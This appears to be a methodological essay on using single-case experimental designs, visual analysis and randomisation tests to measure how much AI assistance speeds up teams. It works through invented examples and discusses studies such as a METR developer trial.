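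The researcher has to control when AI is introduced, because cases that choose for themselves may choose a time when their results were about to change anyway. For example, a team that asks for AI when it is stuck may have been about to solve the problem without it. The second observer is there to check that scores don't depend on who is observing. The two observers should agree at least 80% of the time, or reach 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

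AB and ABA designs fail the requirement of three demonstrations of an effect because they offer only one and two chances, respectively. The number three is a convention, and Kratochwill and colleagues say it has no formal basis. *How Many Tiers Do We Need?* (Lanovaz and Turgeon, 2020) tested it by simulating 10,000 multiple-baseline graphs, half of them with a real effect, and applying a mechanical rule to decide which tiers showed a clear change. Requiring a change in all three tiers cut false positives to 0.1% but detected only 54% of real effects. Requiring a change in two of the three raised false positives to 1.7% and detected 89% of real effects. By the usual standards of statistics, three out of three is stricter than necessary. But the simulation included only random variation, and researchers want repeated effects mainly to protect against outside events and practice.

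Under the 2022 handbook, reviewers also check whether performance was already improving during the baseline, which would make a later improvement ambiguous. They pair each of the last three baseline measurements with each measurement before those three and count how often the later one is better. Six measurements give nine pairs, and the study loses its top rating if the later measurement is better in more than 85% of them, meaning eight or nine if there are no ties. Reviewers use a similar check for whether performance in a withdrawal design returns to its original level. The What Works Clearinghouse calls the 85% limit "relatively arbitrary" and intends it to catch only egregious problems.

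These numerical checks partly address a criticism of the previous version, 4.1. Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues, three of whom had sat on the 2010 panel, made this criticism in *Single-case design standards* (2021). They wanted reviewers to use visual analysis (the structured reading of graphs) to verify that a study meets the design standards, and suggested that version 4.1 may best serve as a standard for meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *Evaluating the design and evidence of single-case experimental designs* (2023) partly supports their view. It found that version 4.1 left the ratings of study designs unchanged but altered how reviewers analyse and combine the evidence. Version 5.0 uses a formula to approximate some of the judgements that a trained reader makes from a graph, which makes reviews more consistent but does not restore the reader's role.

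### How many measurements are enough?

A more practical dispute concerns the minimum number of measurements. In a statement adopted by the research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, Harris and colleagues object to requiring five in every phase. They argue that the experts behind the rule worked mostly on behaviour that an observer can count quickly, such as yelling or making eye contact. An argumentative essay takes much longer, and a child who can't write one gains nothing from failing five times. For decades researchers had stopped after three measurements unless these were unstable.

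Their strongest argument is that more measurements can make an estimate more precise but less accurate. Children who fail repeatedly get bored or discouraged, so their scores may sink during a long baseline, which makes the intervention look better than it is. Fatigue in the later phase makes it look worse.

In 2022 the What Works Clearinghouse raised the minimum for the first baseline to six measurements. But it now accepts three in any phase where all three are identical, so a pupil who scores zero three times in a row needs no further baseline measurements.

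This exception would often apply to hard uplift tasks, but it deserves some suspicion there. Few people in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial completed the core tasks, so a yes-or-no score would have given most of them a flat baseline even while they were learning. With a finer score, teams' results will vary from week to week, which strengthens the case for six measurements.

### AI access as the intervention

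Withdrawing AI is easy and, unlike withdrawing a medicine, rarely harms anyone, but its effects may remain. A team that has used AI for a month may have learned which methods work, and it may still have code and templates that the AI wrote. Researchers can take away the files, but a washout of a week or a month would not remove the knowledge. The second baseline would then be better than the first, and the effect of AI would look smaller than it was.

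The bias can also go the other way. People who come to rely on AI may let their own skills slip, as some of Project Fetch's participants thought they had. If they then do worse without AI than they did before they had it, the second baseline will exaggerate the benefit. A researcher can't tell from the difference between phases alone how much each process contributes.

For interventions with lasting effects, Kratochwill and colleagues recommended in 2010 a multiple-baseline design instead of ABAB. Alternating conditions may still work for short tasks where solving one doesn't help with the next, such as fixing unrelated bugs. Under the 2022 standards, an expert considers the nature of the interventions and the timing of the sessions, not the results, to judge whether carryover between interventions is plausible. That rule is sensible for AI too, because knowledge gained in the AI sessions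 can improve performance in the others without the graph showing any sign of it.

Every single-case design also needs to measure the case many times on similar work. A team can work out how to connect to a particular robot only once, so the researcher needs a series of tasks of similar difficulty, scored in the same way, whose solutions do not carry over much from one to the next. Measuring this often largely rules out long projects. If each measurement took eight weeks, as Hong and colleagues' whole trial did, 20 measurements would take more than three years.

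### Four teams and twenty weeks

Suppose four teams of programmers do one new task every week for 20 weeks, and each task takes a few hours. All teams begin with internet access only. The researcher gives team A the AI in week 7, team B in week 10, team C in week 13 and team D in week 16, and every team keeps it until the end. The researcher can draw the order and the start weeks at random, which also makes a statistical test possible. The times in the table are invented.

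| Team | Weeks without AI | Weeks with AI | Average time without AI | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 7–20 | 200 minutes | 120 minutes |
| B | 1–9 | 10–20 | 110 minutes | 70 minutes |
| C | 1–12 | 13–20 | 150 minutes | 95 minutes |
| D | 1–15 | 16–20 | 170 minutes | 105 minutes |

Team B was faster without AI than team A was with it, so a trial that gave AI only to team A and compared the two teams would have made AI appear to slow people down. Within each team, the time fell by 36% to 40% with AI.

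Suppose also that the weekly times were steady before each change and dropped straight after it. Practice is then a poor explanation, because the teams improved after different amounts of it (6, 9, 12 and 15 weeks). If an improved search engine had caused team A's gain in week 7, the other three teams should have gained that week too. Setting all teams the same task each week helps because an unusually easy task will shorten all four teams' times. If the tasks differed, a team might get an easy one in the same week it received its AI.

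The schedule has enough phases and measurements for the top rating in the 2022 standards, with four chances to demonstrate an effect, at least six measurements before each change and at least five after it. A trial could meet the much lower minimum for the middle rating in eight weeks, with three teams getting AI in weeks 4, 5 and 6 respectively. But with changes only a week apart, one event with a slightly delayed effect could explain the changes in all three teams' results.

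Lanovaz and Turgeon's simulation is a useful guide to the power of the longer version, because four of its five tiers had these phase lengths. With four tiers, requiring a clear change in at least three gave 82% power and a 0.2% false positive rate. Requiring a clear change in all four reduced the power to 45%. The 2010 rules count three clear effects and one failure as moderate evidence, and four clear effects as strong evidence, so a real effect would produce strong evidence less than half the time.

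Those figures assume an average effect of three times the standard deviation of the random variation within a tier. If a team's log completion times vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.2, an effect of that size means working about 1.8 times as fast. If the standard deviation is 0.4, it means working about 3.3 times as fast. The invented teams became about 1.6 times as fast, so the design would probably miss their improvement more often than those figures imply, unless their times were very steady. Unlike σ in the comparison of two separate teams, this variation does not include differences in ability between teams.

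Several things could still spoil the experiment. Team A might tell team B what it has learned, and team B would then improve before it receives the AI. The provider might update the model in week 12, so that the teams receive different interventions. People also need time to learn to use AI, so any improvement after week 7 may be gradual and harder to distinguish from the effect of practice. The researcher could train each team before its first measured week with AI, while the next team stays in its baseline. A few practice tasks before week 1 would help the baselines level off. Boredom is a particular risk for team D, which does 15 tasks without AI and may speed up in week 16 partly because the work has changed.

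Staggering also can't rule out the effect of anything else that arrives with the AI every time. The What Works Clearinghouse gives the example of a study in which one teacher takes every baseline phase and a second teacher joins for every intervention phase. The effect could come from the extra teacher, however many cases show it. An engineer who installs the AI for each team and stays to answer questions would create the same problem. So would the teams' expectation that AI will make them faster, since blinding them is impossible. The researcher can at least keep the staff and equipment constant and have the work scored by people who don't know whether AI was used.

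Even a flawless result would apply only to these four teams and this kind of task. A broader claim would need more such studies, and how many is a separate question.

Project Fetch had only eight participants, but it was not a single-case experiment. Neither team changed condition, so neither had its own baseline, and no one could observe whether a team's performance changed when its condition did. The What Works Clearinghouse would treat the study as a group comparison and reject it because each condition had only one unit, in this case one team. The Clearinghouse calls this an "N = 1 confounding factor" and finds it more often than any other kind of confounding.

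A second day with the conditions swapped would have helped, because each team would then have worked both with and without Claude. But the researchers would have needed a new robot or new tasks, since both teams had already solved most of the old ones. The team that lost Claude would also have kept what it had learned on the first day. And both teams would have switched on the same morning, so the effect would have been tested at only one point in time, and the standards require three.

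## Visual analysis: judging an effect from a graph

A trial like the one with four teams produces four graphs, one for each team. Single-case researchers usually judge whether a team became faster when it got the AI by looking at its graph, which they call visual analysis. *Validity and Judgment Bias in Visual Analysis of Single-Case Data* (Wilbert, Bosch and Lüke, 2021) summarises the argument of the method's defenders that any effect large enough to matter in practice will be visible on a graph. On that view, a statistical procedure that can detect smaller effects adds little practical value.

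### Six features and four steps

Kratochwill and colleagues set out the usual procedure in their 2010 documentation. Within a phase, analysts look at level (the average measurement), trend (the slope of the best-fitting straight line) and variability (how far the measurements scatter around that line). Between phases, they look at immediacy (the change from the last three measurements of one phase to the first three of the next) and overlap (the share of measurements in one phase that fall within the range of the phase before). They also look at consistency (how closely phases under the same condition resemble each other).

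Analysts first check whether the baseline is predictable enough to project forward. If it is, they examine the pattern within each phase. They then compare neighbouring phases to see whether the new measurements differ from what they would expect based on the earlier phase. Finally, they check whether the whole experiment shows the required three such differences. Under the 2010 rules, a multiple-baseline design can be rated as moderate evidence at best if cases still in baseline change just as the first case gets the intervention.

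The comparison is with the projection from the previous phase, not with its average, and the two can lead to opposite verdicts.

### One team, two versions

Here are two invented versions of team A's first twelve weeks, in minutes per task. The team gets the AI in week 7.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady baseline | 204 | 193 | 209 | 198 | 190 | 206 | 131 | 118 | 124 | 112 | 121 | 114 |
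| Falling baseline | 235 | 218 | 209 | 192 | 181 | 165 | 154 | 139 | 128 | 112 | 101 | 86 |

In both versions the team averages 200 minutes without AI and 120 with it.

The steady baseline has almost no trend, so the projection for week 7 is about 200 minutes. The team takes 131. Its slowest week with AI is 59 minutes faster than its fastest week without, so the phases do not overlap. The average falls from 198 minutes in the last three baseline weeks to 124 in the first three weeks with AI, so nearly all of the improvement came at once. An analyst would call this a clear effect, but team A has just one phase of each kind, so its graph demonstrates the effect only once. Judging whether the effect is consistent requires the other teams' graphs.

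With the falling baseline, the phases do not overlap either, and the average drops by 39 minutes between the last three weeks without AI and the first three with it. But the average had already fallen by 41 minutes between the first and second halves of the baseline. Extending the baseline's trend line gives 152 minutes in week 7 and 84 in week 12. The team took 154 and 86, so it improved no faster with AI than before.

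That does not show the AI was useless. Gains from practice usually level off, and if the team's time would have stayed at 165 minutes without AI, the AI had nearly halved it by week 12. The graph is consistent with either continued improvement or a plateau without AI. An analyst who follows the steps would stop at the first step, and the researcher should have kept the team in its baseline until its times levelled off.

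### How often analysts agree

Most real graphs are less clear than the steady version, and analysts disagree about them. Ottenbacher's *Interrater agreement of visual analysis in single-subject decisions* combined 14 studies with 789 raters and found an overall agreement of 0.58, which did not vary with the raters' experience. A later synthesis of 19 articles, *Interrater agreement between visual analysts of single-case data* (Ninci, Vannest and colleagues, 2015), put agreement at 0.76. Two people judging by coin toss would agree on half the graphs, so 0.76 is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The five experts in *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods* did somewhat better, agreeing on 84% of graphs on average, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.66.

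People also judge the same graph differently at different times. Wilbert and colleagues asked 186 first-year teacher-education students to judge 80 simulated graphs of a child's reading speed, and three weeks later asked some of them to judge 40 of the graphs again. The typical correlation between a student's first and second judgments was 0.56. It was lower, at 0.43, for graphs with a trend running through both phases.

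### Seeing effects that are not there

Analysts who agree about a graph can still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Researchers measure analysts' errors with simulated graphs, because they know which of those contain an effect.

Matyas and Greenwood (1990), in *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, showed 27 graphs of single-case data to 37 students on a postgraduate course in single-case methods. The students saw effects that were not there in 16% to 84% of cases, depending on the type of graph, and missed real effects in 0% to 22%. This contradicted the common belief that visual analysts are cautious judges. The 84% deserves some scepticism because each combination of effect size, variability and autocorrelation had only one graph, so a single graph that happened to look like an effect could produce an extreme rate.

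Autocorrelation is the tendency of successive measurements to resemble each other. A team that has a slow week because its code is messy may well have another slow week after it. A run of bad luck can therefore look like a lasting change, and if it begins or ends when the AI arrives, the AI appears to have slowed the team down or sped it up. Autocorrelation also means that each new measurement adds less information. With a coefficient of 0.3 (where 0 means no resemblance and 1 is the maximum), ten weekly times estimate a team's average about as precisely as six unrelated ones would. With a coefficient of 0.6, they are about as informative as three.

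Matyas and Greenwood found that autocorrelations of 0.3 and 0.6 increased false alarms. Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021), in *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, found no significant increase at 0.2, the average an earlier survey had found in published single-case graphs. The results are compatible if weak autocorrelation does little harm. But a team's times may well be more strongly autocorrelated than that average, because the same people carry habits and unfinished problems from one week to the next.

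Lanovaz and Hranchuk gave 1,024 simulated graphs to five experts who taught behaviour analysis and held a doctoral-level certificate in it. One saw effects in more than 40% of the graphs that had none. The expert with the fewest false positives also missed the most real effects. The experts judged between 63% and 74% of the graphs correctly. Since 62.5% of the graphs contained an effect, someone who answered "effect" every time would have done about as well as the two lowest scorers.

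A trend in the data increased false positives for all five experts. Their verdicts also depended partly on the scale of the graph. Half of the graphs used a scale that made fluctuations of the same statistical size look larger. On those graphs, all five experts detected more of the real effects, but three also reported more false positives.

Wilbert and colleagues' students wrongly reported a positive effect in 27% of their verdicts on graphs that had a trend but no effect. On graphs with neither, they wrongly reported a positive effect in only 5% of verdicts, but a negative effect in another 45%. They also missed the simulated intervention about a quarter of the time, although it was strong enough to turn a very weak reader into an average one. The improvement was gradual, without the sudden drop of the steady version above, but people might well improve gradually while they learn to use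 an AI. These students were beginners, but their results still count against the claim that important effects are always visible.

All three studies used graphs with a single change of condition, whereas a proper single-case experiment has at least three changes. If an analyst wrongly sees an effect at a change 25% of the time, the probability of making that mistake at all three is 1.6%, provided the mistakes are independent. With a 40% error rate, it is 6.4%. But the mistakes may not be independent. If every team is getting faster with practice, the same misleading trend will appear on every graph.

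### Decision rules and masked analysts

One remedy is to replace part of the judgement with a rule. Fisher, Kelley and Lomas proposed the dual-criteria method in 2003, in a study where raters had judged only 55% of simulated graphs correctly. The analyst extends two lines from the baseline into the next phase, one at the baseline's average and one along its trend, and counts the measurements that fall on the better side of both. A conservative version first moves both lines a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction of improvement. Lanovaz and Hranchuk required five of five measurements to pass, or at least eight of ten. If each measurement were equally likely to fall on either side, those results would occur about 3% and 5% of the time.

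All six of team A's times with AI are below both lines when the baseline is steady. With the falling baseline, all six are below the average line but none is below the trend line, so the result doesn't count as an effect under the rule.

Swoboda, Kratochwill and Levin (2010) extended the conservative version of the dual-criteria method to ABAB and multiple-baseline designs, and Lanovaz and Turgeon's simulation used the dual-criteria method as its mechanical rule. The method makes verdicts reproducible but not necessarily right. In Lanovaz and Hranchuk's study, the conservative version was correct for 73% of graphs, no better than the best experts, and a trend increased its false positives too. One likely reason is that a line through three or five measurements estimates the underlying trend poorly. Two machine-learning models did better, at 77% and 81%, but the researchers had trained them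 on 96,000 graphs simulated in the same way as the test graphs, and real teams' data may look different.

In masked visual analysis, people still judge the graphs, but they don't know the treatment schedule. *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs* describes the version for multiple baselines. In a trial with four teams, someone other than the analysts would randomly draw the order in which the teams get the AI. The analysts would watch the weekly times without knowing which teams have it. When all four baselines look stable, the first team in the order gets the AI. When the analysts think they can tell which team that is, the next team gets it, and so on. At the end, the researchers compare the analysts' order with the real one.

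Four teams can come in 24 orders, so if the AI has no effect, the analysts have a 1 in 24 chance, or 4.2%, of naming the right order. This is true even if they tend to see patterns in noise. With three teams the chance is 1 in 6, which is too high to be convincing. Even with masking, poor analysts can miss a real effect, and masking fails if they see anything besides the times that reveals the use of AI, such as a transcript or a code sample.

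### Putting a number on the effect

Even a correct verdict does not measure the size of an effect, so researchers have proposed many indices to supplement it. Non-overlap measures are the simplest. The percentage of non-overlapping data is the share of intervention measurements that are better than the best baseline measurement. The non-overlap of all pairs matches every baseline measurement with every intervention measurement, and is the share of pairs in which the intervention measurement is better. Team A's six weeks in each phase give 36 pairs.

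Both measures give 100% for the steady version and 100% for the falling one, because neither accounts for trend. Kratochwill and colleagues suggest removing the trend first, for example by replacing the measurements in each phase with the changes from one to the next. In the falling version, the team's time falls by an average of 14 minutes a week before the AI and 13.6 after it, so the apparent effect disappears. But the same correction would remove the sudden 80-minute drop in the steady version, because that drop happens between the phases. Non-overlap measures also depend little on the size of the effect. If the steady team had taken 185 minutes every week with AI instead of about 120, both measures would still be 100%.

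*Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices* reports a consensus that researchers should combine visual and quantitative analysis. A recent exercise trial for people with multiple sclerosis, *The Effects of In-Phase Bilateral Upper-Limb Exercises on Corticospinal Plasticity*, relied mainly on visual analysis and added randomisation tests and the non-overlap of all pairs.

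Design-comparable effect sizes are meant to put single-case results on the same scale as those of group trials. A group trial usually divides the difference between conditions by the standard deviation among people. A single case has no other people, so researchers used to divide by the variation in that case's own measurements, which is often much smaller. The four invented teams saved 60 minutes on average, which is about 8 standard deviations if they all vary from week to week as much as team A does in the steady version. The design-comparable effect size is only about 1.6, because it also includes the variation between teams, whose baseline averages ranged from 110 to 200 minutes.

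Under an earlier version of its handbook, the What Works Clearinghouse used visual analysis to decide whether an intervention had a positive effect, a negative effect or none. It began calculating effect sizes for single-case studies in version 4.1, and version 5.0 continued this shift. The shift makes sense because anyone can repeat a calculation and get the same answer, which is not true of visual analysis. Effect sizes also put studies on a common scale, so reviewers can use all the evidence on a question. *Approaches for Estimation and Synthesis of Single-Case Studies* gives the example of a review that combined 22 single-case and group studies of read-aloud tools for students with reading disabilities, and estimated an average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations.

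The objection is that the calculation excludes much of the research it is meant to include. King, Nylen and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the impact of design-comparable effect size*, checked 1,425 single-case articles from 33 special education journals and found that about 60% did not meet the requirements for design, number of participants or replications. The share was highest in journals on developmental disabilities. The measure is also an average across cases, so it can't show that an intervention helped one participant greatly and another not at all, which is often what a single-case researcher wants to know.

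Both sides have a point, but uplift researchers can largely avoid the dispute. A common scale is most useful for combining studies that measure different things. When every team's outcome is minutes per task, the researcher can report the minutes each team saved. A design-comparable figure from four teams would also be imprecise. The standard deviation of the four baseline averages is 38 minutes, but with so few teams, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 to 140 minutes.

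### What uplift studies can take from it

The most useful habit to borrow is publishing every measurement. If completion times were already falling before the AI was introduced, averages of 200 minutes before and 120 after would make the AI look very helpful, but readers could see the earlier decline in the twelve weekly times. Completion times also reveal little about a dangerous task, so secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

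Evaluators can also fix their criteria before the first session. The process for judging the six features in *Systematic use of visual analysis for assessing outcomes*, by Ledford, Lane and Severini, could serve as a starting point. The evaluators would state how long the baseline must be, how much trend would disqualify it, and how soon after access a change has to appear. Timing needs particular care with AI. Kratochwill and colleagues warn that a delayed effect is less convincing, but accept one that the researcher predicted and planned for. If evaluators expect a team to need three weeks to learn to use the AI, they should write that down in advance. Otherwise they can explain away an early failure as a learning period, or credit the AI with a late improvement that had another cause.

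Even with fixed criteria, nobody can know how often a particular analyst is wrong without testing them on graphs with known answers. Lanovaz and Hranchuk's results suggest that a professional certificate doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Visual analysis also offers little protection against evaluators who want a particular result. A developer's staff may hope to find no uplift, so they can release a model, or a large uplift that shows how useful it is. They can choose a scale that flattens or exaggerates a change, or give a team the AI just after a bad week. Masking prevents analysts from favouring the answer they want, if someone independent holds the schedule. A randomisation test gives stronger protection, because its error rate comes from the random assignment and does not depend on anyone's reading of a graph.

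## Randomisation tests and randomised tasks

Suppose a team has six similar programming tasks, and a researcher draws three of them at random for the team to do with AI. Those three take 110, 125 and 150 minutes, and the three without AI take 140, 180 and 200. On average the team is 45 minutes faster with AI. But the draw may have put the easier tasks in the AI group, and a randomisation test calculates how likely the draw was to produce a difference at least this large if AI had no effect.

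The test assumes that AI made no difference to any of the tasks, so the task that took 110 minutes with AI would also have taken 110 minutes without it, and the other five times would also have been the same either way. The six times are then fixed, and only the draw is random. There are 20 ways to choose three tasks out of six, and the researcher calculates the difference that each draw would have produced. Only one draw would have favoured AI more than the real one did. It would have assigned AI the tasks that took 110, 125 and 140 minutes, giving it an advantage of about 52 minutes. Including the real draw, 2 of the 20 possible draws favour AI at least as much as the real one did, so the p-value is 0.1.

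### The procedure

The same steps work for any trial with a random assignment:

1. Before the trial, the researcher lists every assignment that would be acceptable and draws one of them at random.
2. Also before the trial, the researcher chooses a statistic, such as the difference between the average times with and without AI.
3. After the trial, the researcher calculates the statistic for the assignment that the draw produced.
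4. The researcher then recalculates it for every other assignment on the list, leaving the measurements as they are and changing only which of them count as "with AI".
5. The p-value is the share of all the assignments, including the real one, that give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one.

*A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* credits the test to the statistician Ronald Fisher. The psychologist Eugene Edgington suggested using it for single cases, and Levin et al. cite a 1975 paper of his. A single case can't be in a treatment group and a control group at once, so researchers randomise the occasions on which they measure it, such as weeks, sessions or tasks.

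Heyvaert, Wendt and colleagues (2015), in *Randomization and Data-Analysis Items in Quality Standards for Single-Case Experimental Studies*, give two reasons for random assignment. It guards against outside events and gradual change, including those nobody has thought of. It also makes the randomisation test possible, which, unlike the standard tests for group trials, needs no assumption about how the measurements are distributed. Successive measurements of one person or team often violate the assumptions of those standard tests.

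Researchers can choose the statistic. For example, if they expect a team to need three weeks to learn to use an AI, they can leave the first three weeks with AI out of the average. They have to decide this before they see the results, because trying several statistics and reporting the best one produces more false positives than the p-value implies.

### A random starting week

In a design with phases, the researcher can randomly choose the week in which the AI arrives, though not the condition for each week separately. In both invented versions of team A's graph, the one with a steady baseline and the one in which the team was getting faster all along, the AI arrived in week 7 and the average time fell from 200 minutes to 120. Suppose the researcher had chosen week 7 at random from weeks 4 to 10, a range that leaves at least three measurements in each phase. The table shows the difference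 in average time, in minutes, that the same twelve weekly times would give for each possible starting week.

| Starting week | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (real) | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady baseline | 56.0 | 61.5 | 66.5 | 80.0 | 72.3 | 63.4 | 59.1 |
| Falling baseline | 80.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

With the steady baseline, the real starting week gives the largest difference of the seven, so the p-value is 1/7, or 0.14. With the falling baseline, the difference is about 80 minutes whichever week is treated as the start. Six of the seven weeks give a difference at least as large as the real one does, so the p-value is 6/7, or 0.86. With this test, readers can distinguish the two versions without judging the trend by eye.

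Even the steady version gives a p-value far above 0.05, because the starting week was drawn from only seven. To reach 0.05, a single team would need 20 possible starting weeks. With at least three measurements before and after the start, the trial would last 25 weeks.

Switching back and forth between conditions gives more possible schedules. Tanious and Onghena applied the test to the woman with a brain injury who received two kinds of occupational therapy in an ABAB design. There are 455 ways to divide the 24 measurements into four phases of at least three each. None of the other 454 schedules would have given as large a difference as the real one, so the p-value is 1/455, or about 0.002.

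When the list is too long to work through, a computer can take a random sample from it. In the trial of video therapy for five people with eating disorders, each person could start on any of 22 days, but no two could start on the same day, which allows 3,160,080 schedules. The researchers compared the real schedule with 999 others drawn at random, and only one of those gave an increase in daily meals at least as large. Counting the real schedule, that is two in 1,000, so the p-value was again 0.002.

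### How small the p-value can get

The smallest possible p-value is one divided by the number of possible assignments. A researcher can therefore calculate it before recruiting anyone.

| What the researcher draws at random | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two teams gets AI | 2 | 0.5 |
| Which two of five teams get AI | 10 | 0.1 |
| Which three of six teams get AI | 20 | 0.05 |
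| The order in which four teams get AI | 24 | 0.042 |
| A starting week for each of three teams, from five possible weeks per team | 125 | 0.008 |
| Which five of ten teams get AI | 252 | 0.004 |
| Which five of one team's ten tasks it does with AI | 252 | 0.004 |

Heyvaert and colleagues point out that a randomisation test at the 0.05 level has no power if fewer than 20 assignments are possible. A trial with two teams against three has only 10 possible assignments, so it could not produce a significant result however much faster the AI made its users.

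With three teams against three, the size of one biology exercise in 2026, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and it requires all three teams with AI to beat all three without it. If a single team breaks this pattern, the p-value is at least 0.1. These figures are one-sided, meaning the researcher decided beforehand to count only results in favour of AI. A researcher who would also have reported a harmful effect has to count extreme results in both directions, which doubles the smallest possible p-value to 0.1. Under the stricter threshold of 0.005 that Kelly and colleagues recommend for new causal claims, only the last two rows of the table could qualify.

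Researchers can overlook this limit. In one experiment that Tanious and Onghena reanalysed, a woman took either a hormone supplement or a placebo in each of six menstrual cycles, with three cycles of each and never the same one more than twice in a row. Only 14 sequences meet these conditions, so the p-value for one participant could not fall below 0.07. Her mood was slightly worse with the supplement, and the p-value was 0.79. But even if her three cycles with the supplement had been by far her best, the result would not have been significant.

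In Koehler and Levin's procedure for staggered designs, the researcher sets a separate range of starting weeks for each place in the sequence, then randomly draws which team takes each place and the exact week it starts within that range. *Power of a randomization test* (Bouwmeester and Jongerling, 2020) gives the example of three participants with two possible starting points each. The 6 possible orders and 2 × 2 × 2 combinations of starting points make 48 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/48, or about 0.021. With five possible weeks per team, there would be 750 assignments.

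The last two rows of the table have the same numbers but require very different amounts of work. One team doing ten tasks can produce as small a p-value as ten teams doing one task each, which is the main advantage of randomising tasks for anyone who can recruit only one team.

### What a small p-value shows

A small p-value from one team's ten tasks is evidence that AI affected how long that team took over those tasks, but not evidence about other teams, because the researcher did not draw the team at random from a larger group. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* calls the conclusion a "tentative causal inference" and distinguishes it from an inference about a population. Results from ten volunteer teams are not evidence about other teams either, though they show whether the effect occurs in more than one team.

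The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If each of the five tasks done with AI took less time than any of the five done without it, the p-value is 0.004 whether the gap was a minute or a day.

The researcher can estimate a range for the time AI saved by repeating the test with different assumed savings in place of zero. If AI saved exactly 30 minutes on each task, for example, adding 30 minutes to the times with AI should remove the difference between the conditions, and the researcher can test whether any difference remains. The savings that the test does not reject form a confidence interval. For the six tasks at the start of this section, the average saving was 45 minutes, and the 90% interval runs from AI adding 10 minutes per task to AI saving 90. There is no useful 95% interval, because 20 possible assignments are too few to reject any amount at that level.

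Carryover, where using AI on one task affects later tasks, also makes the result harder to interpret. It can't by itself make the test reject the hypothesis of no effect too often, because if AI has no effect of any kind, it has no lasting effect either. But the test can detect a different effect from the one the researcher meant to measure. For example, if AI leaves behind messy code that slows down the team's next tasks, the tasks without AI will take longer, and AI will appear to help even if it saved no time on the tasks where it was used. Randomising doesn't prevent this bias, or the opposite bias when a team keeps using what it learned from the AI.

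### Low power

Having many possible assignments allows a small p-value but doesn't make one likely. The chance of detecting an effect depends mostly on its size relative to the ordinary variation in the measurements, and on the number of measurements and cases.

Bouwmeester and Jongerling simulated staggered designs with 2 to 12 participants. They found that a test on a single participant with one change of phase has close to zero power unless the effect is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of that person's measurements and there are more than 40 measurements. They also cite an earlier simulation with four participants and two possible starting points each, in which 80% power required an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations. An effect of that size means working about 1.35 times as fast if the standard deviation of a team's log completion times is 0.2, and about 1.8 times as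 fast if it is 0.4. Such a trial would usually fail to detect an AI that makes teams 20% faster, though a 20% gain could matter a great deal over a year.

Gradual effects, autocorrelation, and overlap between participants' possible starting points also reduced power in Bouwmeester and Jongerling's simulations.

Methodologists disagree about whether autocorrelation can undermine the test itself. Bouwmeester and Jongerling think it can, because measurements that depend on their neighbours are not interchangeable. This objection is sound when a researcher shuffles individual weeks that nobody had randomised. It is much weaker when the researcher drew the schedule at random and compares it only with other schedules that the draw could have produced. If AI has no effect, the weekly times would have been the same under all of these schedules, however closely each week resembled the last. This reasoning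 fits the simulation that Bouwmeester and Jongerling cite on this point, in which the Koehler and Levin procedure kept false positives under control even with considerable autocorrelation but missed more real effects.

### The draw has to be real

A randomisation test will produce a p-value from any data, even if nothing in the trial was randomised. If a manager gave a team AI after a bad month, the test could still compare the actual starting week with all the others, but the p-value would be worthless because the manager was never equally likely to choose the other weeks. Heyvaert and colleagues state that the test is guaranteed to be valid only when the researcher assigned the measurement occasions at random before the experiment began.

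By that standard, the p-value of 0.002 for the occupational therapy is an illustration rather than a finding. Tanious and Onghena chose the list of 455 schedules themselves. The real experiment had four phases of exactly six measurements each, so its schedule seems to have been planned rather than drawn at random.

The rule conflicts with another good habit in single-case research, waiting until the baseline is stable before introducing the intervention. If a researcher waits, the starting week depends on the data. As a compromise, Edgington proposed waiting for a stable baseline and then drawing the starting week at random from the weeks that follow. Another solution, masked visual analysis, hides the random order from the analysts. Heyvaert and colleagues credit Ferron and Jones with a method of this kind that controls the false positive rate.

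Randomisation remains optional in most single-case research. When Heyvaert and colleagues compared 11 sets of quality standards for such research, only two had an item on randomisation, and one of those treated it as if it meant assigning participants to groups. The 2010 What Works Clearinghouse standards by Kratochwill and colleagues mention randomisation tests but do not require a random draw, although Kratochwill and Levin argued for randomising in a companion article. An uplift trial that meets these standards may therefore still have no valid test. To have one, a researcher can write down the acceptable assignments and the test statistic in advance, then have someone outside the trial make the draw.

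### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR trial, is the closest AI research has come to a large randomised single-case experiment. The participants were 16 software developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

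Each developer therefore worked in both conditions many times, as in an alternating-treatments design. Defining the tasks before the coin flip also avoided a problem with earlier field studies, which had counted lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise both counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their times by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced them by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

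The simple ratio of the average times was less favourable still, at 34% longer with AI. Judging by the developers' own forecasts, however, the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that includes the forecasts, which gave the 19% figure. Such chance imbalances can shift the result far more with ten tasks than with 246. A small trial can correct for them in a similar way by dividing each time by a forecast made before random assignment and using that ratio in the randomisation test.

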